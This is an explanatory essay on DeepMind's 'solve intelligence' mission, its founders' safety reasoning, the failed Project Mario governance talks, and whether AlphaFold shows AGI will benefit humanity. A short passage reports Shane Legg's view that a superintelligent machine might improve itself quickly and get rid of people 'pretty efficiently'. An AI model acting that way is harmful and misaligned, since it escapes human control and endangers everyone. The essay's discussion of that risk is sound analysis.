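# DeepMind's mission to "solve intelligence" and AlphaFold as evidence that AGI will benefit humanity

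## DeepMind's two-step mission and the terms needed to follow it

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010 as an independent company, DeepMind, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do about everything the human mind can do. The laboratory's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 2024. Hassabis, who still runs the laboratory, points to AlphaFold when he explains why AGI is worth building despite the dangers he sees in it.

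### The founders and the 2010 pitch

Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. According to *Demis Hassabis*, a biography from the MIT research centre CBMM, he was a child chess prodigy who programmed the best-selling simulation game *Theme Park* at 17, founded a video game studio after Cambridge, and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. His research there connected memory with imagination. Legg became the company's chief scientist. In a 2026 interview, *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis recalled that Legg wrote blog posts in the company's early days predicting when AGI would arrive, at a time when almost everyone thought AI was a dead end. Suleyman was the entrepreneur of the three, and after the sale to Google he led collaborations in areas such as data-centre energy use and patient care. He left DeepMind for another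 post at Google at the end of 2019. When Bloomberg (2025) interviewed him, he had been head of AI at Microsoft for 18 months.

DeepMind's founders pitched investors a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Britain had few venture capitalists in 2010, and those who heard the plan were "quite confused", Hassabis told a Stanford audience in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. "But we really meant it," he said. He was recalling this sixteen years later, but he was already describing the two steps in the same words in public by 2015.

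Hassabis used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI. Ideally, the work would also explain what intelligence is, and so help explain consciousness, creativity and dreaming. He used "everything else" to mean science and medicine, but told the Stanford audience that the phrase has since come to cover much more, including productivity.

Hassabis started with intelligence, rather than physics or cancer, because life was too short for one person to tackle all the questions that interested him as a student, such as what time is and what reality is made of. He reasoned that a tool that made the best scientists faster in every field would do more than one more scientist in any of them. AI could be such a tool if it was a very general learning system, because then there would be no obvious limit to what people could apply it to. The human brain gave him some reason to think this possible. In Hassabis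 and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation with a senior Google executive, he remarks that minds evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes and computers. Google DeepMind makes the same argument on its YouTube channel, where it says that "by solving this one thing" it could help people solve thousands of problems.

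The plan assumes that a shortage of intelligence is a major reason the other problems remain unsolved. That is easier to believe of a disease nobody understands than of one that drug companies ignore because the patients are poor. Hassabis himself brought up these neglected diseases at Stanford. He hopes AI will make finding drugs so cheap that a company could develop treatments for those patients without needing a return.

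DeepMind's first programs under this plan played games, which have clear scores and let a program practise endlessly without hurting anyone. An early system, DQN, learned Atari games from the screen's pixels and an instruction to maximize the score. For months it could not win a single point at *Pong*, while the company's money, a couple of million dollars, was running out. It later learned 49 games. "Games are just our training domain", Hassabis said in an interview published by Packt; the aim was general algorithms for real-world problems.

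### AGI, narrow AI and general-purpose models

Much of this plan depends on the intelligence being "general", meaning that it can be applied to many different tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, lacked this generality. Hassabis, then a student, came away more impressed with Kasparov, who could hold his own against a supercomputer and also speak five languages, drive a car and talk politics. Deep Blue could only play chess, because its makers had written rules of thumb for the game by hand and programmed the machine to search through enormous numbers of moves, and very little of that was useful for anything else.

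Deep Blue and AlphaFold are both narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaFold learned from data, but a system can learn and still be narrow. Hassabis calls AlphaFold a specialised system that borrows many ideas from general ones. The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered several board games with one method, which makes it more general than Deep Blue but far less general than a person.

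A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many unrelated tasks. Google's Gemini is DeepMind's main example. Google Cloud describes it as working across text, code, audio, images and video, so the same model can draft a letter, correct a program and describe a photograph. People in the industry also call these "foundation models" because developers build other products on them. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

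None of this is yet AGI by Hassabis's strict definition, a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the mind as the standard because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Early in 2026 he said that current systems would clearly fail. They could solve very hard mathematics problems but could get elementary ones wrong when the phrasing changed, and they could not come up with a conjecture worth a mathematician's time. He has no doubt that models like Gemini will be a central part of any AGI, but he calls it an open question whether making them larger is enough. Even so, he told the Stanford audience a few months later that AGI was only a few years off, perhaps around 2030.

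Other people use the term more loosely, for example to mean a system that can do most paid work as well as people can. A forecast of AGI is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which meaning they are using.

### How the wording changed

DeepMind has described its purpose in several ways since 2010, and the differences bear on what counts as success.

After the sale to Google, the company cut the slogan to its first half. In October 2014, DeepMind's *Who We Are* page gave the mission as only "Solve Intelligence". (The page also gave 2011 as the founding year, though Hassabis has consistently said 2010.) A line underneath described combining machine learning with neuroscience to build "general-purpose learning algorithms", which are easy to confuse with today's general-purpose models. A general-purpose algorithm is a learning method that engineers can reuse by training a new system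 for each task, as DeepMind did for each Atari game, whereas a general-purpose model is one trained system that handles many tasks.

The second step reappeared the following year, along with a comparison to the Moon landings. Hassabis told a Google event that the idea behind DeepMind was "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", and said that more than 100 research scientists were already at work (International Business Times UK, 2015). The comparison added scale and concentrated effort to the 2010 pitch. It fits the first step better than the second, because Apollo had one goal and everyone could see when it had been reached, while solving "everything else" has no end point.

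Two undated versions of the mission have a softer ending. A DeepMind profile on the careers site Escape the City reads "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." A welcome page by DeepMind gives the mission as "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity". Both keep the order of the steps, but the promise changes from solving problems to doing good. The welcome page also names humanity as the beneficiary, which the original slogan did not.

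In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, written for the company's anniversary, Hassabis (2019) reversed the order of the slogan. He wrote that DeepMind's mission had been "to unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". This version puts the answers first and makes intelligence the means of getting them. It narrows "everything else" to the biggest questions, which is close to what Hassabis says he meant all along. It also explicitly includes the aim of understanding intelligence as well as building it, which the slogan only implied.

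Google DeepMind now states on its *Responsibility & Safety* page that it wants "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Compared with the earlier mission, this wording adds a standard of conduct but leaves out solving intelligence and any mention of science. It also doesn't require AGI to come before the benefits. Lila Ibrahim, who joined the company as chief operating officer in 2018, argued in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that anyone working in technology should make responsibility a priority.

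AlphaFold fits DeepMind's current mission wording better than the 2010 slogan. Under the slogan, it was a piece of step two that arrived while step one was unfinished. The current wording only calls for AI that benefits people, so a chatbot or a weather forecast could also qualify. This looser wording suits a laboratory that now supplies Google's products as well as doing science, but makes it harder to tell from the mission alone why the laboratory needs to build AGI.

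Google DeepMind still uses the older language. *Finding humour in AI*, a page about life at the company, describes a community committed to "solving intelligence", and the company's main page about itself describes AGI as a possible source of one of history's greatest transformations. Hassabis repeated the two steps in early 2026 in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, and he told his Stanford audience that the company might go back to them.

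### Main events, 2010 to 2024

- **2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2014:** Google buys the company in January. Reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million: Fortune gives about $500 million, and *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the relationship, gives $600 million. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. He says he chose Google for its computing power, which would bring AGI closer.
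- **2016:** AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, defeats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Hassabis had been waiting for a program to produce a new idea of its own, and AlphaGo found strategies that human players had missed. The AlphaFold project began as soon as the team got home from Seoul.
- **2020:** DeepMind presents AlphaFold 2, the version that predicts protein structures accurately enough for laboratory scientists to use.
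- **2021:** Alphabet, Google's parent company, sets up Isomorphic Labs under Hassabis to design drugs with AI.
- **2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. According to Hassabis, even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects.
- **2024:** Hassabis receives the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work on AlphaFold.

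### Proteins and why their shape matters

Proteins are molecules that carry out most of the functions of living things. They contract muscles, carry oxygen in the blood and let nerve cells fire. Each protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and a gene specifies their order. Within milliseconds, the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. That shape largely determines what the protein can do, because molecules act on each other where their surfaces fit. Misfolded proteins play a part in illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease.

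A protein's shape is a good clue to its function but doesn't fully explain it, because proteins move and change shape as they work, and they work together with other molecules.

Finding a protein's shape by experiment is slow and needs expensive equipment. Over several decades, structural biologists worked out about 150,000 structures, while scientists know of some 200 million proteins. Reading the sequence of amino acids is far easier, so for fifty years researchers wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence alone, a task called protein structure prediction. Hassabis and Manyika put the number of possible shapes for an average protein at roughly 10³⁰⁰, more than a computer could list in the age of the universe. AlphaFold instead learned from the known structures which shapes are plausible. Hassabis describes protein folding as a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens new branches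 of research, and the branch he mentions most often is drug discovery.

### From a drug target to an approved medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a molecule in the body, called the drug target, and changing what it does. The target is usually a protein. Researchers first need evidence that acting on the target would help against the disease. Then they look for a compound that binds to the target and repeatedly alter it until it binds well, reaches the right part of the body and seems unlikely to do harm. A drug candidate is a molecule that a company has chosen to develop further but that no regulator has approved.

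Researchers next test the drug in laboratory dishes and in animals. A drug is "preclinical" until a person has taken it in a trial. Human testing then usually has three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in a small number of people, mainly to see whether it is safe and at what dose. Phase 2 tests it in patients to look for the first signs that it works. Phase 3 tests it in large groups, often against a placebo or the best existing treatment, to establish whether it works well enough to justify its side effects. The company then submits the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

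Hassabis told Fortune that the whole process of developing a drug takes about ten years on average and costs billions of dollars, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. He did not say from what stage he was counting. A success rate for drugs that enter human trials excludes projects abandoned earlier, in the laboratory.

A protein's structure is useful mostly near the beginning of this route, when chemists work out where on the target a compound might bind. It is much less useful for judging whether the target was the right one, or for predicting how a patient's body will respond over months of treatment. Hassabis called knowing the structure "only one small part of that whole process".

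## Why founders who feared AI decided to build it

Solving intelligence, the first half of DeepMind's plan, meant building a technology that Shane Legg, one of the three founders, considered the greatest danger of the century. He warned about it before he helped start the company and continued to do so afterwards, including to job applicants. The founders went ahead because they expected somebody to build AGI whatever they did, and they thought a careful group of scientists had the best chance of doing it safely. After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, they spent about seven years trying to stop Google from having sole control of any AGI they built.

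### Legg's warnings, 2009 to 2011

Legg settled on his forecast around 2001, when he was a software engineer. After reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted decades of exponential growth in computing power, he concluded that human-level AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He took the idea seriously enough to go back to university, where he wrote a doctoral thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". According to a 2023 TIME profile, he first met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London.

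The two bonded over a lecture that Legg gave that year. It may have been his talk at Birkbeck College on 31 October, which in any case gives a good idea of what he was telling people at the time. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described that talk two days later. Legg spent most of his 43 slides on technical progress, such as an algorithm called MC-AIXI that had learned tic-tac-toe and simple computer games without anyone building good strategies into it. On the last slide he drew this together into a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. He assumed that desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning), and that neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be trying to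 build brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. But nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", then the term for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

Wood could think of two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which looked very hard because people were working independently all over the world. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. A reader replied that people probably couldn't create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, which might be too late. Within about a year, Legg had started an AGI research group himself, a response Wood had not listed.

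His forecast held up fairly well. By the early 2020s many groups were working towards AGI on very large computers, although language models trained on text had overtaken the brain-like designs he had in mind. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he saw a 70% chance of researchers solving the safety problem by 2028.

In 2011, when DeepMind was already running, Legg answered a questionnaire on the risks of AI for the online forum LessWrong. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, he distinguished extinction within a year of something like human-level AI from extinction within a million years. For the first, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even 5% is high for someone whose company is trying to build such AI, but the question assumed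 that the AI was badly done, so this was not his estimate of the overall chance that AI kills everyone.

He also thought AI was unlikely to cause prolonged suffering, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently". He expected that engineers who understood a human-level system would make it much more intelligent, and that it would then probably improve itself, perhaps very fast. He said the world needed to spend much more on these risks, but the bigger obstacle was cultural, since so few people believed that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. Yet he saw a danger in changing their minds, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

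The interviewer also asked what achievement would put human-level AI within five years. Legg said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry what it had learned from one game to another. DeepMind, which Legg was helping to lead, was soon working towards much the same sign of approaching AGI with its Atari program, DQN. DQN met only the first part of his test because it had to learn each game from scratch.

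### The Singularity Summit and Thiel's money

DeepMind reached its first big investor through people who worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer, had once wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI but had come to fear that it would destroy humanity. He worked on making it safe at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, argues that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. She also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel.

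Hassabis met Thiel in 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who took superhuman AI seriously long before AI worked well. Thiel had been a chess champion, so Hassabis talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and did not mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told this story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis had nobody else to ask, so he accepted about $2 million from Thiel for half the company, by Mallaby's figures.

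Much of what outsiders know about the next few years comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him and on interviews with critics and rivals, including his estranged co-founder Suleyman. The book is unusually well informed, but much of it rests on the memories of the people involved, several of whom have since fallen out.

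Thiel's partners soon wanted to know what DeepMind's product was. Hassabis found the question odd because he believed the company was working on the biggest invention in history. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more, partly because the company had become too expensive.

People on LessWrong were already worried about where such investments would lead. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an early post there, discussed a $15 million investment in Vicarious, another AGI start-up, by Thiel's firm Founders Fund and the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures. It estimated that if this led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, and a third of the money paid for basic research, the result would be about 1,500 person-years of work by people with strong incentives to make progress and much weaker incentives to be safe. The $450 million figure turned out to be far too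 low, since Google alone later spent nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research, according to what Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations.

### The case for building AGI carefully

Legg had sketched a strategy in 2009, before DeepMind existed. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct design had any hope of producing something safe. Legg thought that relying on one highly constrained effort meant almost certain failure. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Meanwhile, researchers would develop general ideas about safety. When one team began to get close to AGI, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

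DeepMind brought much of this inside one company. The founders' reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. AGI is coming, whether or not any particular company works on it.
2. The group that builds it first will have the most influence over how safe it is, so that group should be careful and scientific.
3. Safety researchers cannot get far without real systems to study.
4. Careful people should therefore build AGI themselves, and put more of their effort into safety as they get closer.

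In the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he expected AGI. Computing power and data were growing exponentially, which gave researchers a growing incentive to find algorithms that could use them. Better algorithms in turn made more computing power and data more valuable. He reasoned that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that big things would start to happen. If he was right, one company could achieve little by staying out of the field.

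But an incentive only influences people who believe in it, and in 2010 very few did. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the leading researchers in deep learning, had thought his prediction "pretty crazy". They changed their minds only in 2023. A company that showed sceptics what was possible would also encourage them to compete with it.

Legg pointed to the need for real systems when the LessWrong interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make one safe. He said some theoretical questions were worth studying, but abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

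A LessWrong reader objected that trying to understand AGI concretely is not the same as trying to build it. Researchers could study a space of possible designs and verify that it was safe before exploring it. Manhattan Project physicists did something like this when they calculated, before the first atomic bomb test, that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Judging by his answers, Legg could reply that the physicists already had a good theory of nuclear reactions, whereas AI researchers had no comparable theory of intelligence and so couldn't reliably verify a design on paper. He could also point to his Halloween scenario, in which other groups would be building while the careful researchers were verifying. Later experience supports his view that researchers need real systems. The Google DeepMind safety work he listed for Patel included interpretability (studying what goes on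 inside a model), red teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) and tests for dangerous capabilities, all of which are hard to do without a working model. Still, safety researchers can learn a lot from a model that isn't the most powerful. The chicken-and-egg argument gives a reason to build something, but it doesn't establish how powerful a system the researchers need or when they should stop.

Yudkowsky had a different doubt. In a conversation about his institute's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. Legg's plan avoids part of this problem, because the safety researchers would work for the same organisation as the builders and know them well. But it still leaves the most important safety work until after the builders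 have chosen a design for its performance.

The safety work also started slowly. DeepMind was founded partly on safety grounds but went about three years without hiring a safety specialist. Legg told Patel that the first, hired in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career. This fits Legg's view that the obstacle was cultural. Legg thinks DeepMind's open discussion of safety and its published papers gave the field some credibility, which is plausible given how few others with money were interested.

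He acknowledged, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but found it hard to judge by how much. AlphaGo changed some people's minds about AI, but other researchers had created ImageNet, the image collection that drew a lot of investment into the field. He added that different groups often have the same good ideas at around the same time, and that many of DeepMind's results would have come before long anyway. This is a fair defence against the charge of speeding up AI, but it weakens the case for building AGI first, because a careful company with rivals close behind has little time to stop and make its design safe before one of them overtakes it.

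Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, drew the opposite conclusion from Legg's warnings. He told TIME that the risks, which Legg himself admits are enormous, justify halting the development of ever more powerful systems. Legg believes the safety problem may be easier than people think, and that a capable and ethical AI could make the world much better. They also disagree about whether a halt is feasible. It would work only if everyone could be made to join, and the founders had planned on the assumption that someone would keep building AI.

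Hassabis had been set on building AI since his teens, and his interest did not begin with safety. He turned down a job offer worth more than a million dollars in today's money to study computer science. For him, the safety argument mainly affected how to build AGI. The argument may still be right, but it deserves close examination because it supports what he already wanted to do. Mallaby found the same attraction to the work in other scientists. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he worked on a technology that he expected governments to use to terrorize people, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

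### The plan for one careful project

Hassabis hoped to have no serious rivals. He imagined bringing the best scientists together in a secluded research centre, where they would work only on safe superintelligence. A team without rivals could take as long as it needed to check its work without the risk of losing a race. Legg's 2009 scheme is compatible with this, since his competing teams would all have belonged to one parent organisation.

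The Manhattan Project was Hassabis's model. As Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis liked to point out that DeepMind's first office was beside the London pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, but in 1945 he petitioned in vain against using it on Japanese cities. The government that had paid scientists to build the bomb decided how to use it.

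DeepMind also needed funding. Elon Musk became interested after he and Hassabis each described their own work to the other as the most important in the world. Musk said that a colony on Mars would keep humanity going if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk there. Musk invested in DeepMind and later tried to buy it, but he could not match Google's computing power.

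### The 2014 safety condition and the SpaceX meeting

The founders sold on the condition that Google set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the technology. Suleyman pushed for this harder than DeepMind's other leaders. The board was meant to give people other than Google's managers some say over AGI, but Google declined to name its members, so outsiders could not judge whether it was independent enough to overrule anyone.

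The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year Musk and Sam Altman had started OpenAI as a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious. In Mallaby's telling, he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

Musk had his own reasons. He was still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google, and he had quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. OpenAI's founders said that AI should belong to everyone, not to a profit-making company. DeepMind had justified its own existence with much the same argument, that AGI was coming, the people in the lead could not be trusted with it, and a more responsible group should therefore build it. Anyone who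 trusts himself more than his rivals can use that argument, and each new laboratory that uses it makes the race harder to slow. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they mustn't destroy humanity.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. What he reports is partly evidence against this, because a failed bid and a late-night argument at a party had so much to do with the split. With different people, the race might have started later. But a single careful project could have lasted only if every billionaire and every gifted researcher with doubts about Google had left AGI to Hassabis for a decade or more, and it is hard to believe that they would have. DeepMind was well ahead at the time and stayed fairly relaxed until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

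### Project Mario

After the safety board failed, DeepMind's leaders sought protection through ownership and company law instead. Their talks with Google were code-named Project Mario, and Mallaby is the main source for them. One proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent directors, so that neither company could outvote the other without the support of at least some of the independents. DeepMind was to become a "global interest company", a new kind of body with a duty to the world as well as to its owners. The plan involved about $15 billion of funding.

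Hoffman, despite his part in OpenAI, pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent. This gave DeepMind's founders a little bargaining power, but at the rate Google was spending on the laboratory, the money would have lasted little more than a year. DeepMind had sold itself to Google to get computers, and its continuing need for them now made it difficult to leave. By about 2017, Hassabis was also at odds with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Google's founders had a better grasp of what AI might become, but they were no longer active enough in the company to settle the matter.

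Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a newspaper investigation that supports the outline of this account from separate sources. People familiar with the plans said the founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks had ended without success. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

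That was close to the reverse of what the founders had asked for. The 3-3-3 plan would have given Google a third of the votes, but now Google executives would form a majority of the reviewers. No outside body could hold Google to the purposes for which the founders had started the company. Hassabis and his colleagues had only their influence as Google's leading AI scientists. The 2023 merger with Google Brain tied the laboratory still more closely to Google, and in August 2026 Hassabis handed over its daily running and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a memo in which he said he did so to "focus on the big picture".

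## How AlphaFold is used as an argument for building AGI

DeepMind's founders never got the legal guarantees they wanted over AGI, so people have to judge whether AGI will serve humanity largely by what the lab has done so far. Hassabis usually points to AlphaFold. He and his colleagues call it a "proof point", and have used it to support claims as narrow as AI's usefulness to biologists and as broad as Hassabis's whole vision for AI. The case for building AGI needs several further steps beyond AlphaFold's success.

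### AlphaFold as a "proof point", 2024 to 2026

On 9 October 2024, the day he learned that he had won the Nobel Prize, Hassabis said in a written statement that he hoped people would come to see AlphaFold as "the first proof point of AI's incredible potential" to speed up science (Google DeepMind, 2024). This claim did not mention AGI. Fortune (2024) reported a broader version from his press conference that day, in which AlphaFold was the "first proof point" of AI's potential to improve billions of lives. The written statement also mentions billions of lives, but in a different sentence, so the reporter may have combined the two ideas.

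At the press conference, Hassabis was careful about how much credit he gave AI. He said people had to ask the question and develop the hypothesis first, and that AI systems "can't do any of that". Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) also quotes him saying AI "just sort of analyses data right now".

In his Nobel lecture on 8 December, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) made a more ambitious case. He called AlphaFold "a proof point that could usher in a new era of 'digital biology'", by which he meant treating living things as information-processing systems that AI can model. He thought this success might carry over to other problems that have an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of which ones are better, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. A program can then learn a model of the problem and use it to search only the promising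 possibilities. AlphaGo searched for good moves this way, and Hassabis thought a similar program could search for good drug molecules. He listed other DeepMind projects, on eye disease, genetic mutations, nuclear fusion, new materials and weather forecasting, and finished with AGI, which he called "the ultimate general-purpose tool to help us understand the universe".

Most of the lecture is a case for more programs like AlphaFold. The projects on his list were separate systems for separate problems, and he did not explain how they lead to AGI.

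In an interview that Fortune published on 11 February 2026, Hassabis connected the phrase to medicine. He said that improving human health was the first thing he had wanted to use AI for, and that "AlphaFold was the proof point that this could be possible."

Manyika gives the broadest version of the argument in his introduction to a conversation with Hassabis, published in the journal *Daedalus* in early 2026. He writes that Hassabis's ultimate goal was to use AI to solve scientific problems and understand the deepest mysteries of the universe, and adds, "His first proof point for this vision was AlphaFold". In his own answers, Hassabis makes the narrower, more technical claim that systems like AlphaFold show ordinary computers can model more of nature's complexity than people had thought.

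In a conversation at Stanford on 22 May 2026, which McDowell published, Hassabis called results like AlphaFold "unequivocal goods" but said "there aren't enough examples. There should be 20 AlphaFolds". He wanted the industry to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it, so that the public could see why people like him had spent their lives on AI. He made the same point later that year in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile that describes AI as deeply unpopular in America. By then, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), he had also become Alphabet's chief scientist, a move he said would give him more time for scientific breakthroughs and for Isomorphic Labs.

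AlphaFold is a finished result, so it is more persuasive than a promise about future benefits, particularly when the argument comes from a company with something to sell. Amodei (2024), who runs DeepMind's rival Anthropic, warned in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies that talk about AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists". Scientists outside Google can test AlphaFold's predictions against experiments instead of taking the company's word for it. But an attractive example can also make people feel better about a technology than they have reason to. Mallaby called the protein project "AI with a smiley face painted on it" in Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*.

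### Four things "proof" could mean

People who call AlphaFold proof that AGI will benefit humanity could mean at least four different things, and good evidence can support one of them without settling the others.

**AI can make one important discovery.** AlphaFold is enough to show this because only one example is needed. Hassabis similarly calls the human brain the "only existence proof" that general intelligence is possible. (Given what he said at the press conference, it would be more accurate to say that people can make an important discovery with AI.) But AlphaFold would have shown this just as well if DeepMind had kept the program secret and then failed at every other scientific problem it tried.

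The argument assumes that discoveries like AlphaFold are typical. Twenty of them would help support that assumption, but the number of failed projects would also matter. Twenty successes in thirty attempts would be a reason to expect many more, while twenty in a thousand would suggest that researchers had found the few problems that suited their methods. Even with the better record, a company could have made all twenty discoveries with narrow AI and charged heavily for each, so the record would be weak evidence about the company's generosity or the effects of AGI.

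**DeepMind shares its results.** It gave away its predictions for some 200 million proteins. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that it was only right to give something back, since his team had trained AlphaFold on structures that other scientists had made public. He also believed that researchers around the world would do far more with the predictions than one organisation could. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reports his view that companies should not commercialise the "fundamental science layer", but that the real commercial opportunity lies in drug discovery. The free database is therefore weak evidence about who will be able to afford a drug that Isomorphic Labs designs. Sharing results also doesn't show that a laboratory could control an AGI it built.

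Showing that AGI will be good on balance would require counting its harms as well as its benefits. DeepMind did something like this for AlphaFold when it consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics to make sure that the benefits outweighed the risks. But AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules. Frontier AI can do much more, and Hassabis said at Stanford that people could use it to cure diseases but also to design pathogens or launch cyberattacks. AGI could also be good on balance without making any major scientific discoveries. If it safely took over most of the world's paperwork, for example, many people would be better off, but DeepMind's hopes for science would not be met.

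### The argument in five premises

To get from AlphaFold to the conclusion that building AGI is justified, one needs something like the following premises:

1. AlphaFold has brought large benefits to science and will bring them to medicine.
2. A programme aimed at general intelligence made AlphaFold possible.
3. More general systems will bring similar benefits across many fields.
4. Those benefits need general systems.
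5. The benefits justify the risks of building such systems now and in this way.

Someone who accepts the first three premises has reason to expect a lot of good from AGI. Premise 4 is needed because narrow AI might do the same good. If it could, AlphaFold would be a reason to build more narrow systems like it, and people could have the benefits without the dangers that Legg warned about. Premise 5 weighs the benefits against those dangers. Its last words, "now and in this way", matter because a person could want AGI but want it built later, or by an international body instead of competing companies.

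### Which premises Hassabis states

In the statements above, Hassabis makes a more modest argument than this one. He argues that AI has already helped to solve one important scientific problem, that more general AI could help to solve many others, and that the benefits are worth pursuing if people manage the risks. He says a good deal in support of premises 1 to 3, but he rejects part of premise 4 and does not defend all of premise 5.

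He states premise 1 explicitly. As evidence of the benefits to science, he cites the number of researchers who use AlphaFold, which he put at more than two million in his Nobel lecture and three million in a later talk at Stanford. He expects the medical benefits to come in the future, which is why he tells his colleagues to stop talking about curing cancer and do it.

Hassabis supports premise 2 with the company's history, in which researchers who had set out to build AGI applied some of the methods they had developed on games to proteins. At Stanford, he described protein folding as "a really analogous problem in science to what we'd solved in Go". In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he says the goal was always AI that could tackle important problems in science. All this supports the claim that work towards AGI led to AlphaFold. Premise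 2 can also mean that nobody would have built AlphaFold without a programme aimed at AGI, but Hassabis does not make that stronger claim in these statements.

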